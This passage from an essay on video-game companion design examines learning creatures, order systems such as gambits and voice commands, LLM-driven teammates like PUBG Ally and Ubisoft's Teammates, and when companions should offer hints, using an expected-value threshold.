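Ades, in *my creature wont learn to sleep at night*, had nearly the opposite problem. Ades wanted the creature to sleep at night and rewarded it when it woke up, but the game kept reporting that the creature would sleep more when tired. That would have been the right lesson for many players. Night and tiredness often come together, so the program can't determine from one reward which of them the player cares about.

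The timing of punishment also caused problems. Another player on Slashdot complained about a cow that pulled up bushes. It threw one at a villager, one at some food and one at a tree, then ate the fourth, and the player slapped it each time. The player wanted to teach it to leave bushes alone, but each slap came after the cow had thrown or eaten the bush, so the slaps may have taught it four separate lessons about throwing and eating instead.

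Players sometimes couldn't tell whether the creature had learned anything. The game gave no message when they stroked a creature after a fight, so Gooda, in *K.U.N.G.F.U*, compared two creatures. Gooda stroked only one of them after its fights, before it could start showing off, so that it wouldn't take the stroke as praise for showing off. By its 69th fight, this creature was much more aggressive than the other, which only began to improve around its 95th. With one creature in each condition, something else could easily have caused the difference, and Gooda couldn't tell whether the strokes had taught the creature aggression or a particular style of fighting.

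Gooda also reloaded one saved game ten times and saw exactly the same fight each time. The creature's fighting may therefore have looked more random than it was because players couldn't see what it had learned.

Misunderstandings could build on each other. One player in the forum thread *Self-Sufficient and Occupied Creature?* described slapping a creature for wanting to play. It later refused to sleep, so the player slapped it when it merely sat down. When it still went a long time without sleeping, the player slapped it for waking up. By then, it was afraid of its owner. Another player there had a creature that wouldn't act without guidance and stared in one direction for hours, much like Dyckhoff's mindless drone.

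In *My creature is a pain to educate* (2007), a player beat an ape every time they saw it eat a villager, but the ape kept eating them. It could also learn from the meals the player didn't see and so couldn't punish, and a villager presumably satisfied its hunger more than a fence did.

Many players loved the creature anyway. A 2005 Slashdot review of the sequel called the creature one of the most entertaining things about the first game, though it said training was often "a source of headaches". In the comments on Tale of Tales' *Black & White*, one person kept replaying the game and said it never grew old, and others enjoyed the bond that came from the creature's attention to them.

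Some of the pleasure came from crediting the creature with more than it could do. Shortly before release, Peter Molyneux, the head of Lionhead, told a story in GameSpot's *Black & White Updated Q&A* about a colleague's creature that got tired of playing catch with his, heated a rock in a fire and slipped it into his creature's pile. His creature burned its hands. Wexler says the creatures couldn't plan sequences of actions, so the colleague's creature more likely dropped a rock in a fire and later moved it, without planning a practical joke. It seems that designers, like the players Dill describes, can invent clever explanations for what creatures do.

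### Habits in role-playing games

Capcom's *Dragon's Dogma* (2012) applies this kind of learning to companions who fight beside the player. The player creates a permanent companion, called a main pawn, and can hire two more pawns, usually made by other players. Each pawn has "inclinations", such as attacking the strongest enemy first or healing allies, and the main pawn's inclinations shift with the player's orders and conduct in battle. Pawns also learn enemies' weaknesses by fighting them, and can bring back knowledge of quests from other players' games.

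Orders are ambiguous evidence of what a player likes. A player may call the pawn back because it's standing near a cliff, but if they do this often, the pawn can end up hovering beside them instead of fighting. The player can correct this by sitting down with the pawn at an inn and answering questions about how it should behave, or by buying an elixir that strengthens a chosen inclination. In *Dragon's Dogma 2* (2024), the player picks one of four inclinations when creating the pawn, so the starting preference is explicit.

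The party members in *Dragon Quest IV* (1990) learn about enemies, not about the player. In the last chapter of the original version, the player controls only the hero directly and sets a general tactic for the others, such as saving magic or concentrating on healing. The others choose their own actions and gradually learn which spells work on which monsters. The priest Kiryl became notorious for casting instant-death spells on bosses that were immune to them. Learning from experience works poorly against bosses because the party meets each one only once or a few times. Later versions let players give every character direct orders.

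A spell either works on a monster or doesn't, so each attempt can correct Kiryl's beliefs. But if a pawn wrongly concludes that its player likes caution, the player has to correct it.

### Showing the lesson and letting players change it

In *Postcard from GDC 2005*, Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau (2005) reports on a tutorial that two AI researchers, John Laird and Michael van Lent, gave to game developers. They listed several benefits of learning, including more believable behaviour, a personalised experience and new kinds of games such as *Black & White*. They also warned that designers have less control, that learning can take a long time, and that a character may get stuck or become unreliable.

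Getting stuck in its habits was a particular risk for the creature in *Black & White*. Molyneux told GameSpot that it learned best between the ages of three and eight, with one year equal to about an hour of play, and that it could get set in its ways. A player might therefore teach it most of its habits while still learning how to teach. One player reports in *Creature training guide* that breaking a habit was possible but could be hard.

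The first game showed players messages about some lessons, but only after the reward, when the creature had already learned the wrong thing. Molyneux later called the learning system flawed. In GameSpot's *Black & White 2 Updated Q&A*, he said that players of the sequel could see the creature's thoughts, teach it a specific lesson, and teach it something different if they changed their minds. If players can see that the creature has learned to avoid eating only when it isn't hungry, they can correct it before it gets hungry and eats another villager.

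The sequel's creature also announced what it was about to do in a large thought bubble. Computerwoche's *Black and White 2* called the creature dumb and quoted its plan to "go munch on those rocks". The bubble didn't make such plans any better, but it let the player see them before the creature acted.

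## Letting the player give orders: buttons, scripts and voice

A player who trains a companion with slaps and strokes has to wait for it to act and then hope it draws the right lesson. An order comes before the action and can state what the player wants, which leaves the companion much less to infer. But giving orders takes effort, and in a fight it also takes time that the player may not have. Long before companions could understand speech, developers had found several ways to make orders quicker and easier to give.

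### Aim and press

In LucasArts' shooter *Star Wars: Republic Commando* (2005), the player leads three other clone soldiers, Scorch, Fixer and Sev. What an order means depends on the object the player aims at. According to Game Informer's *Where's My Sequel* (2012), aiming at crates may let the player send a soldier there to take cover, while aiming at a high vantage point can let the player send Sev there to snipe.

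According to the magazine Armchair General, the game displays the available order when the cursor passes over a suitable place, so players can see how the squad will interpret an order before they give it. If the game offers "snipe" and the player wanted "take cover", they can aim somewhere else.

For orders that don't concern a particular object, the player sets how the whole squad behaves. MobyGames' *Star Wars* lists settings such as searching for enemies, staying close and holding position, and calls the scheme a "one-touch" system. Alec Meer returned to the game several years later in *If only there were more games like Star Wars*. Meer credits a single key with making the squad easy to control, while players of other squad games still struggled with banks of hotkeys and awkward menus.

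The soldiers also reply to orders. One of the game's developers told GameSpot that clever AI would be wasted if the characters couldn't express what they were thinking. The developer's first list had about 50 situations where the squad should speak, including responses to the player's commands. A reply confirms that the order got through, so the player doesn't have to turn round and check.

The button only covers orders that designers have thought of. If nobody has marked a roof as a sniping position, the player can't send Sev up there, even if the view is good. The scheme can also require orders that should be unnecessary. GamesRadar's *Star Wars Republic Commando*, a preview of the unfinished game, complains that the player had to tell each wounded clone in turn to use the healing station they were all slumped against. The clones could have healed without being told, since there was almost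 no risk of misjudging what the player wanted.

### Writing the rules in advance

*Final Fantasy XII* (2006), a role-playing game by Square Enix, lets players write much of their companions' behaviour as rules called gambits. Each gambit combines a target with an action, such as "ally with less than 50 per cent health: cast Cure". The player ranks the gambits, and when a character is ready to act, the program uses the first one that applies, much like a small behaviour tree.

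Suppose the player gives a healer these three rules:

1. Fallen ally: use a Phoenix Down, an item that revives people.
2. Ally with less than 50 per cent health: cast Cure.
3. The party leader's target: attack.

| Situation | Rule that applies | What the healer does |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is healthy and the leader is fighting a wolf | 3 | Attacks the wolf |
| The leader drops to 40 per cent health | 2 | Cures the leader |
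| The leader is at 40 per cent and another ally has fallen | 1 | Revives the fallen ally |
| Everyone is healthy and the leader isn't attacking anything | None | Waits |

In the third situation, the leader has to survive another turn without help. A player who cares more about the leader can swap the first two rules. If the attack rule came first, the healer would never heal anyone while the leader was fighting, because that rule would always apply.

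In *Final Fantasy XII*, the player writes down the kind of rules that *Black & White*'s creature had to work out from slaps and strokes. But the player has to know in advance what they want, and the game has to offer a suitable condition. Players buy many of the conditions in shops as the game goes on.

A rule can also go wrong when circumstances change. The rule "Any enemy: cast Fire" works until the party meets a monster that absorbs fire, and then the companion heals the monster every turn. The player can interrupt with a direct order or switch the rule off, but has to notice the problem first.

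The third rule in the healer's list avoids some of this trouble because it refers to whatever the leader is attacking now. The player decides before the fight that the healer should help with the leader's target, then picks that target during the fight by attacking it. In *God of War*, Atreus similarly shoots at the enemy Kratos is fighting.

### Choosing every move

*Persona 3* (2006), a role-playing game by Atlus, follows a group of students who fight monsters after dark. In the original version, the player chose moves only for the hero. The hero's teammates acted on their own, though the player could set a general tactic for them, such as healing or knocking enemies down.

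The player chooses a tactic once and it can last for many turns, but the companion still picks the spell and the target. Mitsuru, one of the friends, became notorious for casting a charm spell when players wanted her to do something else. The game ended if the hero fell, even if the friends were still standing, so a healer with the wrong priorities could lose the player an hour's progress.

*Persona 3 Portable* (2009) let players choose every party member's moves, and kept the tactics for those who preferred them. In a ten-round fight with four characters, full control means 40 decisions instead of ten. The game waits while the player thinks, so the extra decisions don't put anyone in danger, as they would in a shooter. But a party member who never acts unprompted also seems less like a friend.

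| Method | Player's effort | Precision | When circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitive button | One press per order | Limited to orders the designers attached to objects | The player has to give a new order |
| Rules written in advance | A lot before the fight, little during it | High, within the conditions the game offers | The companion adapts if a rule covers the change, and otherwise may do something silly |
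| General tactic | An occasional choice | Low | The companion adapts, though perhaps not as the player would |
| Direct control | A decision for every move | High | The player adapts every turn |

All of these methods let the player tell a companion what to do, but they rarely let the player say why. If a player sends a soldier to the crates to distract the guards, the soldier receives only the order to go to the crates, although a spoken order can include the reason.

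### PUBG Ally

A few older games took spoken commands, but players had to memorise specific phrases, according to Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026). A language model can handle ordinary wording, including phrases the studio didn't anticipate.

Krafton's PUBG Ally is the most prominent attempt to put such a companion into a commercial game. In *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, players land on an island, search for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. From 17 June to 1 July 2026, PC players could team up with an AI character called Ella in a trial mode, Ally Duo. According to PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026), the mode was limited to one map, Sanhok, and required a suitable NVIDIA graphics card. The player held down a key to speak and released it to send the message. Ella always landed with the player and left the match if the player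 died.

In an interview published by NVIDIA (2026), which supplied much of the technology, Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son of Krafton explain what happens to a player's order.

1. A speech-recognition model turns the player's voice into text.
2. A small language model reads the text and requests the information it needs from the game, such as nearby items or the state of the fight. The game supplies this as text too, for example that Ella has 24 of 30 bullets left.
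3. The language model produces a reply, one or more actions, or both.
4. A text-to-speech model speaks the reply, and a behaviour tree carries out the actions.

A game event can also start this process, so Ella sometimes speaks or acts without an order.

All of the models run on the player's computer. Krafton tried larger models running in data centres, but their replies often arrived too late for a fight. The language model it chose has two billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That is very small by current standards, and Krafton compressed the model so that it, the other models and the game would fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

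Even a small language model is too slow for some tasks, such as reacting when somebody shoots at Ella. The behaviour tree therefore handles moving, aiming and immediate reactions in combat by itself, while the language model works out what the player means, coordinates with them and talks. Krafton's announcement, as reported by 문 (2026) in *크래프톤, '배틀그라운드'에 AI 캐릭터 첫 도입 예고*, also puts picking up items among the fast tasks and planning strategy among the slow ones.

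If the player says "let's hold the house on the hill" just as an enemy opens fire, the behaviour tree can have Ella shoot back while the language model is still processing the order. But because two systems control her, Ella might say she's covering the player while she is running after a helmet. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that Krafton's head of AI, Lee Kang-wook, considered keeping speech and action consistent the hardest technical problem.

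Krafton made the job easier by limiting Ella to a single map and sorting the game's items into those she could use, those she could recognise but not use, and those that didn't exist in this mode. A larger model with a detailed description of all this produced example responses, and Krafton trained the small model to imitate them. The examples also taught the small model to check the game again before stating a fact, because a count of the enemies from ten seconds ago may already be wrong.

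Players could say anything to Ella, but she could act only on what Krafton had provided for. According to the patch notes, she might not know about equipment introduced after May, such as a new scope, so she might be unable to follow even a clear order to look for one.

### How well Ella followed orders

Before the public test, Krafton rented Internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ella. It first scored those versions with a formula based on measurements of Ella's speech and actions, but the testers ranked them quite differently. Krafton then adjusted the formula to match what players valued. Kim and Son say that players consistently appreciated quick responses and the sense that Ella was there with them.

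Outside accounts are less flattering. *PUBG Ally Duo*, AllThings.How's guide to the mode, says Ella followed basic orders and pointed out items the player had asked for. But she also marked an enemy through trees more than 200 metres away, then insisted no enemies were in sight when some were plainly visible. She reported that a crate of supplies was gone while it was still there, and once stood without firing while an enemy shot at her from point-blank range.

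One unsigned guide can't show how often these mistakes happened, but they affected both halves of the system, the language model and the behaviour tree. Krafton had trained the language model to check for enemies instead of relying on memory, so the contradictory reports suggest that it didn't always check, or that it misinterpreted the result. The behaviour tree was supposed to handle returning fire at close range, which shouldn't have required any understanding of speech.

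Some of the scorn on launch day had little to do with how Ella played. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) describes her as painfully artificial, but that judgment was based on a demonstration video.

The programme of the AI and Games Conference in November 2026 lists a talk by Kim on what Krafton learned from players and the live test. In June, Krafton gave figures for how much it had tested Ally, but not for how often Ella carried out an order correctly. Her success rate would be the most useful figure for judging whether speech works better than a button.

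### Teammates and Starship Troopers

In November 2025, Ubisoft (2025) presented Teammates, a prototype shooter that it had tested with a few hundred players. The player leads two robots, Sofia and Pablo, and can talk to Jaspar, an assistant without a body that explains things and changes settings. In the opening fight, the player has no weapon and has to win by directing the robots.

Scullion (2025), in *Teammates, Ubisoft’s ambitious voice AI tech demo*, describes directing two AI teammates by voice. He sent Sofia behind a grey pillar and Pablo behind a red truck, then told Pablo to prepare to shoot the guard on the right when he gave the word. Pablo replied that he was waiting. When the guard turned his back, Scullion said "Fire", and Pablo shot him.

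This way of giving the order suits speech well. Scullion explained the complicated part, including who should shoot whom, while nothing urgent was happening. At the critical moment he needed only one word, which worked like the button for Atreus's arrows, except that Scullion had chosen its meaning himself a few seconds earlier.

Sofia and Pablo also combine a language model with more traditional programming. In GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025), Xavier Manzanares of Ubisoft says that the robots can shoot, take cover and follow as usual, and that the language model adds information about what the player wants and what is happening in the world.

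The model gets that information as text, so somebody has to write a description of every object. These descriptions let Scullion refer to a "red truck" even though no designer had made it a cover point for that order. But GamesBeat reports that the assistant couldn't read some graffiti because nobody had described it. When asked about healing, Jaspar gave directions for finding health packs, although the demonstration had neither. A context-sensitive button avoids this problem because it only offers actions that exist.

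Letting players say anything also lets them ask for things no studio wants. Scullion recalls that when Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to one of its games, players got him to shout slurs within hours. Ubisoft gave its characters firm values and added filters. It also tries to discourage players from provoking the characters by awarding no points for it.

Qualcomm, a chip maker, takes a similar approach in *Starship Troopers: Extermination*, a shooter about soldiers fighting giant insects. The AI and Games Conference's *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026), the outline of a talk by Murali Mantravadi, describes the company's MindSand Behavior Engine. The engine combines the player's spoken order with the state of the game, the soldiers' personalities and what they can perceive. A language model turns this into a plan of dialogue and actions for the whole squad, and the game's existing code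 handles movement and other details.

Suppose the player says "cover the gate while I fix the generator". The model might put one soldier on each side of the gate and a third next to the player. The existing code would then find their routes, avoid obstacles and play the animations. A bad plan may send soldiers to the wrong gate, but the existing code should still keep them from walking into walls. Mantravadi also presents the arrangement as a way to add spoken orders to a commercial game without rewriting it. This is a company's description of its own product, but Krafton and Ubisoft chose a very similar division of labour, which suggests that it solves a real problem.

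### Vague orders

People leave a lot out when they speak. "Stand behind a barrel" doesn't specify which barrel, or which side of it counts as behind. In footage Ubisoft showed to Engadget (*Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates*), Sofia received this order and took into account where the player was looking. The player's view helps indicate the target, as the crosshair does in *Republic Commando*. Which side counts as behind probably depends on where the enemies are, since the barrel should hide the companion from the guards rather than from the player.

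Giving a reason for an order can make up for sloppy wording. In one fight, Scullion told Sofia to take the right and annoy the guards so that Pablo could flank them, also on the right. Taken literally, this sends both robots to the same side and spoils the flanking. Sofia answered that she would cause a big ruckus to distract the guards. A button press would have given her only a location, but from Scullion's words she had picked up the purpose of the order, which would still make sense if he had mixed up left and right.

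When neither the view nor the purpose makes the player's meaning clear, the companion can ask. When Scullion told Jaspar that he was colour-blind, Jaspar listed four types and asked which he had. Scullion only had to answer "The third one". The question interrupted little because there was no shooting at the time.

The Teammates robots also disobeyed orders that put them at risk, according to GamesBeat. This makes them seem more like people, and it could save a player from a careless order. But a player who asks for a decoy wants the companion to take a risk, and Sofia's ruckus was presumably risky too. Guckelsberger and colleagues rank self-preservation last among a companion's duties, which seems right here. A companion that rates an order as too dangerous could at least say so before refusing, because the player may have information it lacks.

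### The time it takes to speak

Ubisoft's early characters needed more than three seconds to react to speech. Maxime Sazadaly, an engineer on the project, said players don't see a character as intelligent if it takes that long, even when it does the right thing. Computer Weekly reports that the team aimed for less than two seconds and got down to 1.5.

It used faster models and cut the text describing the game world by 30 per cent. The program also now passes the first usable action to the behaviour tree as soon as the language model has written it, so Sofia can start running to the car while the model is still writing her reply.

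Delays still vary. When GamesBeat's reporter tried the demonstration, replies sometimes took a couple of seconds. Google had just released a new model, and Tommy Thompson, who runs the AI and Games conference, blamed busy servers. Krafton avoids the network, but Ella's models share a graphics card with the game, and PUBG's patch notes advise players to lower their graphics settings if her responses seem slow.

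Saying the order also takes time. "Sofia, take out the other one, quickly" takes perhaps two seconds. If the response takes another 1.5 seconds, Sofia acts 3.5 seconds after the player started to speak. An enemy running at five metres per second has covered 17.5 metres by then. Faster models can reduce only the 1.5 seconds, so a button will probably remain better for urgent, simple orders.

### Orders overtaken by events

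Suppose the two guards swap places while Pablo is waiting for the word, so that "the guard on the right" is now a different guard. If the program chose a guard when Scullion gave the order, Pablo will shoot the original one. If it interprets the phrase again at the word "Fire", he'll shoot the other. The original guard seems the better choice here, because the player was probably watching him. But if the order was to shoot whoever comes through the door on the right, only the place matters. The companion has to infer whether the player meant a particular person or a place.

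The companion also has to work out when an order has expired. A player who says "watch the left window" rarely adds "until we leave the house". If the companion takes the order literally, it stays at the window while the player drives away, but if it drops the order too easily, the player will find the window unguarded and stop trusting the companion.

CAPIR assumes an 80 per cent chance each turn that the player keeps the same target, and a similar assumption could help a companion judge how long an order still applies. If an order makes the target certain, the chance that the player still hasn't switched after five turns is 0.8⁵, or about a third, unless the player's moves provide more evidence. That certainty should fade much more slowly for a window in a firefight than for a ghost in a maze, and somebody has to choose the rate. Checking the game again, as Ella's model does, shows whether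 enemies are still outside the window, but not whether the player still cares about them.

Some requests should still apply long after the player makes them. Krafton gave Ally a memory that carries over between matches, and one tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle. From the next match on, Ally found Beryls without being asked. Players liked this, and it took one sentence instead of a long series of strokes. But "find me a Beryl" and "watch the left window" are both plain orders, and nothing in their wording shows that the first is a lasting preference and the second should end when the player leaves the room.

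## When to speak: hints, warnings and remarks

Players liked it when Ella kept finding Beryls after a single request. They are often less grateful for unrequested help, whether it is a hint, a remark or an action. Speech is especially risky because a companion can step aside if it blocks a doorway, but it can't take back a puzzle answer it has given away.

### The break-even point

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research studied the same decision in office software. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing.

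Whether the program should act depends on four possible outcomes, one for each combination of whether the user wants help and whether the program gives it. Here are the outcomes for a spoken hint, with invented values.

| | Player wants help | Player doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Companion speaks | +4 | −6 |
| Companion stays quiet | 0 | 0 |

Only the differences between speaking and silence matter, so the table counts silence as zero. Let *B* be the benefit of a wanted hint (4 here), *C* the harm of an unwanted one (6), and *p* the probability that the player wants help. On average, speaking is worth:

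*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is zero when *p* = *C* / (*C* + *B*), so the companion should speak only if *p* is higher than that. With these values, the threshold is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. If the companion is 70 per cent sure, speaking is worth 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 point. If it's 50 per cent sure, speaking loses a point.

Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. Concentration therefore raises the threshold, and hurry lowers it. If concentration doubles the harm of unwanted help to 12, the threshold rises to 0.75. If a hint tells players only what they already know, *B* is zero and the threshold is 1, so the companion should never give it.

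Horvitz adds a third option, which is to ask. Suppose that asking "Do you want a hint?" gains 3 points if the player wants one and loses 1 point if not. The companion should then stay quiet when the probability that the player wants a hint is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and give the hint when it is higher. But if the question annoys players who don't want a hint, so that asking them loses 4 points instead of 1, asking is best only between 0.57 and 0.67.

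The companion can also wait, and for puzzles this is often better than the simple rule suggests. Suppose it's 65 per cent sure that the player wants help, which is above the threshold for speaking, and speaking now is worth 0.5 points. If waiting another minute would make the player's wishes clear but reduce the benefit of a hint from 4 points to 3, waiting is worth 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 points, so the companion should wait.

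Warnings are different because they may be worthless a second later. If an enemy is about to attack from behind, a needed warning might be worth 20 points and an unnecessary one might lose 2. Speaking is then worthwhile if the probability that the player needs the warning is above about 0.09, so the companion should shout even if the player has probably noticed the enemy.

### Why timers go wrong

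A game has to estimate *p* from what the player does. It can track the time since the player last made progress, how many times they have failed at the same thing, and what the camera is pointing at. Time is the easiest to measure, but players may take a long time because they are stuck or because they are exploring.

Suppose 100 players enter a room with a puzzle, and 30 of them will want a hint.

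| Situation | Want a hint | Don't want one | Share who want one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the room | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Still there after two minutes | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| Still there after five minutes | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| Still there after two minutes, and failed the same jump three times | 14 | 4 | 78% |

With a threshold of 0.6, a hint after two minutes comes too soon, because it annoys 42 people and helps 27. Waiting five minutes is good enough, but it leaves some players frustrated for three more minutes. Some of them can be helped sooner by giving the hint at two minutes to players who have also failed repeatedly.

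Failure can also mislead, since a player may be enjoying practising a hard jump. The camera's direction can mislead as well, because someone staring at a lever may not realise that it moves or may be about to pull it. In a preview of *Metroid Prime 4*, Kotaku complained about characters who talk through every lull in the action, because a player may be busy thinking when nothing is happening in the game.

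A player can also be stuck without wanting help. Jens Andersson, design director of *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle*, says in Xbox Wire's *Mechanisms Become Mechanics* (2024) that he can enjoy spending a long time on a hard puzzle. Even if a game could detect with certainty that he was stuck, it would be wrong to give him the answer.

### Navi and Fi

The best-known companion who talks too much is probably Navi, the fairy who follows the hero in Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998). She gets the player's attention by shouting "Hey!" and "Listen!" According to Nintendo's *Where the Name Navi Came From*, she began as an impersonal marker. Once she had a name, the developers thought of having her talk, which gave them much more text to write.

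Shigeru Miyamoto, who led the game, called her advice the game's biggest weak point in a 1999 interview, quoted in translation by Nintendo Life (2022). He said that advice suited to each player's situation would have taken as long to make as a whole game, so the team left her repeating herself at what he called a "stupid" level. He also thought more sophisticated hints would have made her lapses stand out more. He wanted to remove the system, but thought this would be even less friendly to players, such as those who came back after a month and had forgotten what they were doing.

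Miyamoto also said that players needed hints in different places, with no consistency. If a designer sets one hint timer for a whole room, the delay will therefore be wrong for some players.

Many readers who commented on the article defended Navi. Several said she mostly waits for the player to press a button before explaining anything. One blamed her shouting, and claimed that nobody complains about the fairy in the next game, who works in much the same way but makes a tinkling sound. People who comment may not be typical readers, but these remarks suggest that how a companion offers a hint can annoy people more than the hint itself.

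Fi, the spirit who lives in Link's sword in *Skyward Sword* (2011), got worse reviews from the same readers. Carter, in *Here’s some of the quality of life upgrades coming to Zelda*, says that she interrupted constantly and, late in the game, gave away entire puzzle solutions. She also kept Link out of one very hot area until she had warned him that he would burn. A player who would have learned this by taking one step inside lost the chance. According to one of Nintendo Life's readers, Fi also announced that Link was low on health when the game was already beeping to signal it. That remark has no benefit, so its threshold is 1 and she should never make it.

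For the 2021 high-definition version, Nintendo said that Fi would appear only in story scenes or when necessary, and that players could otherwise summon her for advice. *New Trailer Highlights Skyward Sword HD's Quality-of-Life Improvements* (Berlinger, 2021) reports that a glow at the end of the sword's handle and a brief ding replaced the interruptions when Link is near something of interest. Fi can still offer help at the wrong moment, but the player only hears a ding. Berlinger's article and Nintendo Life's both appeared before the game came out, but a reader who commented on Nintendo Life's article after the release said that Nintendo had fixed the problem pretty well.

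### Atreus, Aloy and MacKenzie

In *God of War Ragnarök* (2022), Kratos's companions, including Atreus, give hints about puzzles. TheGamer says they spoiled puzzles within seconds, while Inverse says they often revealed solutions within minutes. Either delay could be too short, depending on the puzzle.

The game's narrative director, Matt Sophos, told an interviewer that the team hadn't tuned the hints well enough by the end of production. TheGamer reports that the countdown to the first hint seems to have been too short. Sophos said the studio had received no playtest feedback about characters talking too much.

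TheGamer also mentions an existing option for toning down the chatter, which didn't seem to help much. Inverse says the original settings could extend the time limit on certain puzzles but did nothing about overeager hints. The two outlets may be describing the same setting.

An option to reduce hints arrived almost two years after the game's release. Push Square's *God of War Ragnarok PC Lets You Reduce Puzzle Hints* (2024) reports that the PC version introduced it in September 2024. It later reached the PlayStation 5, where, according to PlayStation's patch notes, it allows "more exploration time and trial and error", which timed hints can cut short. Players can choose how cautious the companions should be, much as LookOut let users set their own thresholds for asking and acting. But players have to find the option in the menu and switch it on, and those who don't know about it still get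 the early hints.

In *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), Aloy, the character the player controls, thinks aloud. She isn't a companion, but her remarks cause the same trouble. Gamepur's *Horizon Forbidden West update makes Aloy talk less* calls her frequent comments during exploration and puzzles one of the main criticisms of the game. It quotes the notes for patch 1.06: "Aloy will not mention her stash quite as often as before." The patch reduced only her remarks about the stash, which holds items she can't carry. This is a smaller change than the headline suggests, and it wouldn't by itself stop her from giving away a puzzle's solution.

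*Metroid Prime 4: Beyond* (2025) had a different problem, because many fans of the series wanted no companion at all. The games are known for leaving the heroine, Samus, alone on a hostile planet, but here an engineer called Myles MacKenzie keeps sending her directions by radio. GamesRadar+'s *Metroid Prime 4* describes players sharing ways to silence him. Some thought he did enough harm to justify turning the voice volume all the way down, even though that silences every other character too.

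Nintendo had tried to prevent this. GamesRadar+'s *Metroid Prime 4 devs wanted to "make sure" MacKenzie "wasn't annoying"* translates a statement in which the developers told the magazine Famitsu that they had made him absent-minded and rather cowardly so that he wouldn't annoy people. The article's writer didn't mind his jokes but objected to being told where to go, and making him funnier or humbler wouldn't fix that.

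Opinions of MacKenzie varied. A review carried by Michigan Public (2025) found him far worse than reported and the other sidekicks annoying too. A month after release, Nintendo Life thought people had warmed to him, and said he was much less obnoxious in the full game than in the opening section, which journalists saw first. It also reported that people searching the game's files had found over 30 minutes of unused dialogue for the soldiers who accompany him, so the studio seems to have cut some chatter before release.

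### Hints the player asks for

In *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* (2024), Andersson's team let players request hints by photographing a puzzle with Indy's camera, so the game does not need to infer whether they want help. Players can see that hints are available when they look at a puzzle, and further photographs bring more detailed hints. Andersson told Xbox Wire that it is "annoying and stressful" when a game keeps telling players that hints are available just because they have spent a little longer exploring.

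When a player asks for a hint, *p* is close to 1. The game still has to decide how much to reveal, but the player controls that too, because a player who needs only a nudge can stop after the first photograph. Suppose a door needs three statues turned to face the sun. The first photograph might make Indy wonder about the statues, the second might make him notice the sun carved on the ceiling, and a third might give the solution.

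In GamesRadar+'s *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle overcomes God of War Ragnarok's overeager tip-giver issue*, the game's director, Jerk Gustafsson, says the camera also let the studio include medium-to-hard puzzles without worrying that someone would get stuck. The hardest optional puzzles give no hints. PC Gamer's *Before Googling for a guide in Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* calls the camera the best in-game hint system its writer has seen, and compares it favourably with searching for a guide online.

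Nintendo used requested hints in its remake of *Ocarina of Time* for the 3DS, its handheld console. Players can watch short "Hint Movies", but only by going to certain places, such as a particular rock. In *One Mistake is Too Many*, a discussion published by Nintendo, the developers say that solving a Zelda puzzle makes players feel clever and that the hints mustn't take this away. They edited the movies repeatedly to find the right place to stop, sometimes cutting the last fraction of a second. Testers who were new to the game got stuck in places the developers had never imagined, but said the movies let them reach the end.

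The walk to the rock discourages players from asking too soon, but it also makes it harder for those who really are stuck to get help. With either system, players have to realise that they need help. Someone who has misunderstood the goal may spend an hour doing the wrong thing without noticing. Players also can't ask for a warning about an enemy they haven't seen, so a companion in a dangerous place sometimes has to speak first.

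### How a game picks a remark

Valve developed a system that picks the unprompted remark best suited to the moment. Ruskin (2012), a programmer at the studio, explained it in a conference talk. The system grew out of several games, including the zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead*, in which computer-controlled survivors fill in for missing players and have to call out things like ammunition in a dark corner, as a friend would.

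Writers give each line a rule, which is a list of conditions that must all be true. The game then works as follows:

1. An event prompts a search for a line. A character may have seen a zombie, for instance, or it may be time for the check that the game makes every few seconds for idle talk.
2. The program collects facts about the world, such as the map, the character's health, who is nearby and which lines the character has already said.
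3. It finds the rules whose conditions all match the facts.
4. It picks the rule with the most conditions, since this is the most specific. If several tie, it picks one at random.
5. The character says the line, and the program can record new facts, such as that the character has now said it.

Suppose a companion sees a zombie at a fairground, and the player is healthy.

| Conditions for the line | Do they all match? | Score |
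|---|---|---|
| Sees a zombie | Yes | 1 |
| Sees a zombie; the player is badly hurt | No | None |
| Sees a zombie; at the fairground | Yes | 2 |
| Sees a zombie; at the fairground; hasn't said this line before | Yes | 3 |

The companion says the last line. When it sees another zombie, the rule for that line no longer matches, so it makes the general remark about the fairground. If no rule matches, it says nothing.

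The same conditions limit how much characters talk. A fact can expire after a set time, which keeps two parts of a running joke from coming too close together. Some lines also require a random number below 30, so that players don't hear them too often. In a conversation, the program looks for each reply only after the previous line has finished. If a zombie attacks Ellis while Coach is talking about his favourite band, Ellis doesn't answer, because his reply requires that he isn't in danger. Ruskin recommends cutting long speeches into short pieces so that they too can stop when the situation changes.

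Short, who saw the talk, noted that characters don't try to achieve anything through this dialogue but give a strong illusion of awareness. Writers, not the program, judge whether the player will want to hear a remark. They do this in advance, when they decide that a joke should play only when there is no danger or that a line should play only once. Horvitz allows for this, saying that designers can set thresholds directly without calculating expected values.

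Rules like these could also improve puzzle hints. A writer could add conditions to the usual timer, so that the companion gives a hint about a lever only if the player has spent two minutes in the room, has failed three times and hasn't yet touched the lever. The companion would then never recommend a lever the player had already pulled. The drawback, as Miyamoto said, is the amount of work. The *Left 4 Dead* games had more than ten thousand lines, and hints tailored to every half-finished puzzle could require many more.

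### Cooldowns, whispers and sighs

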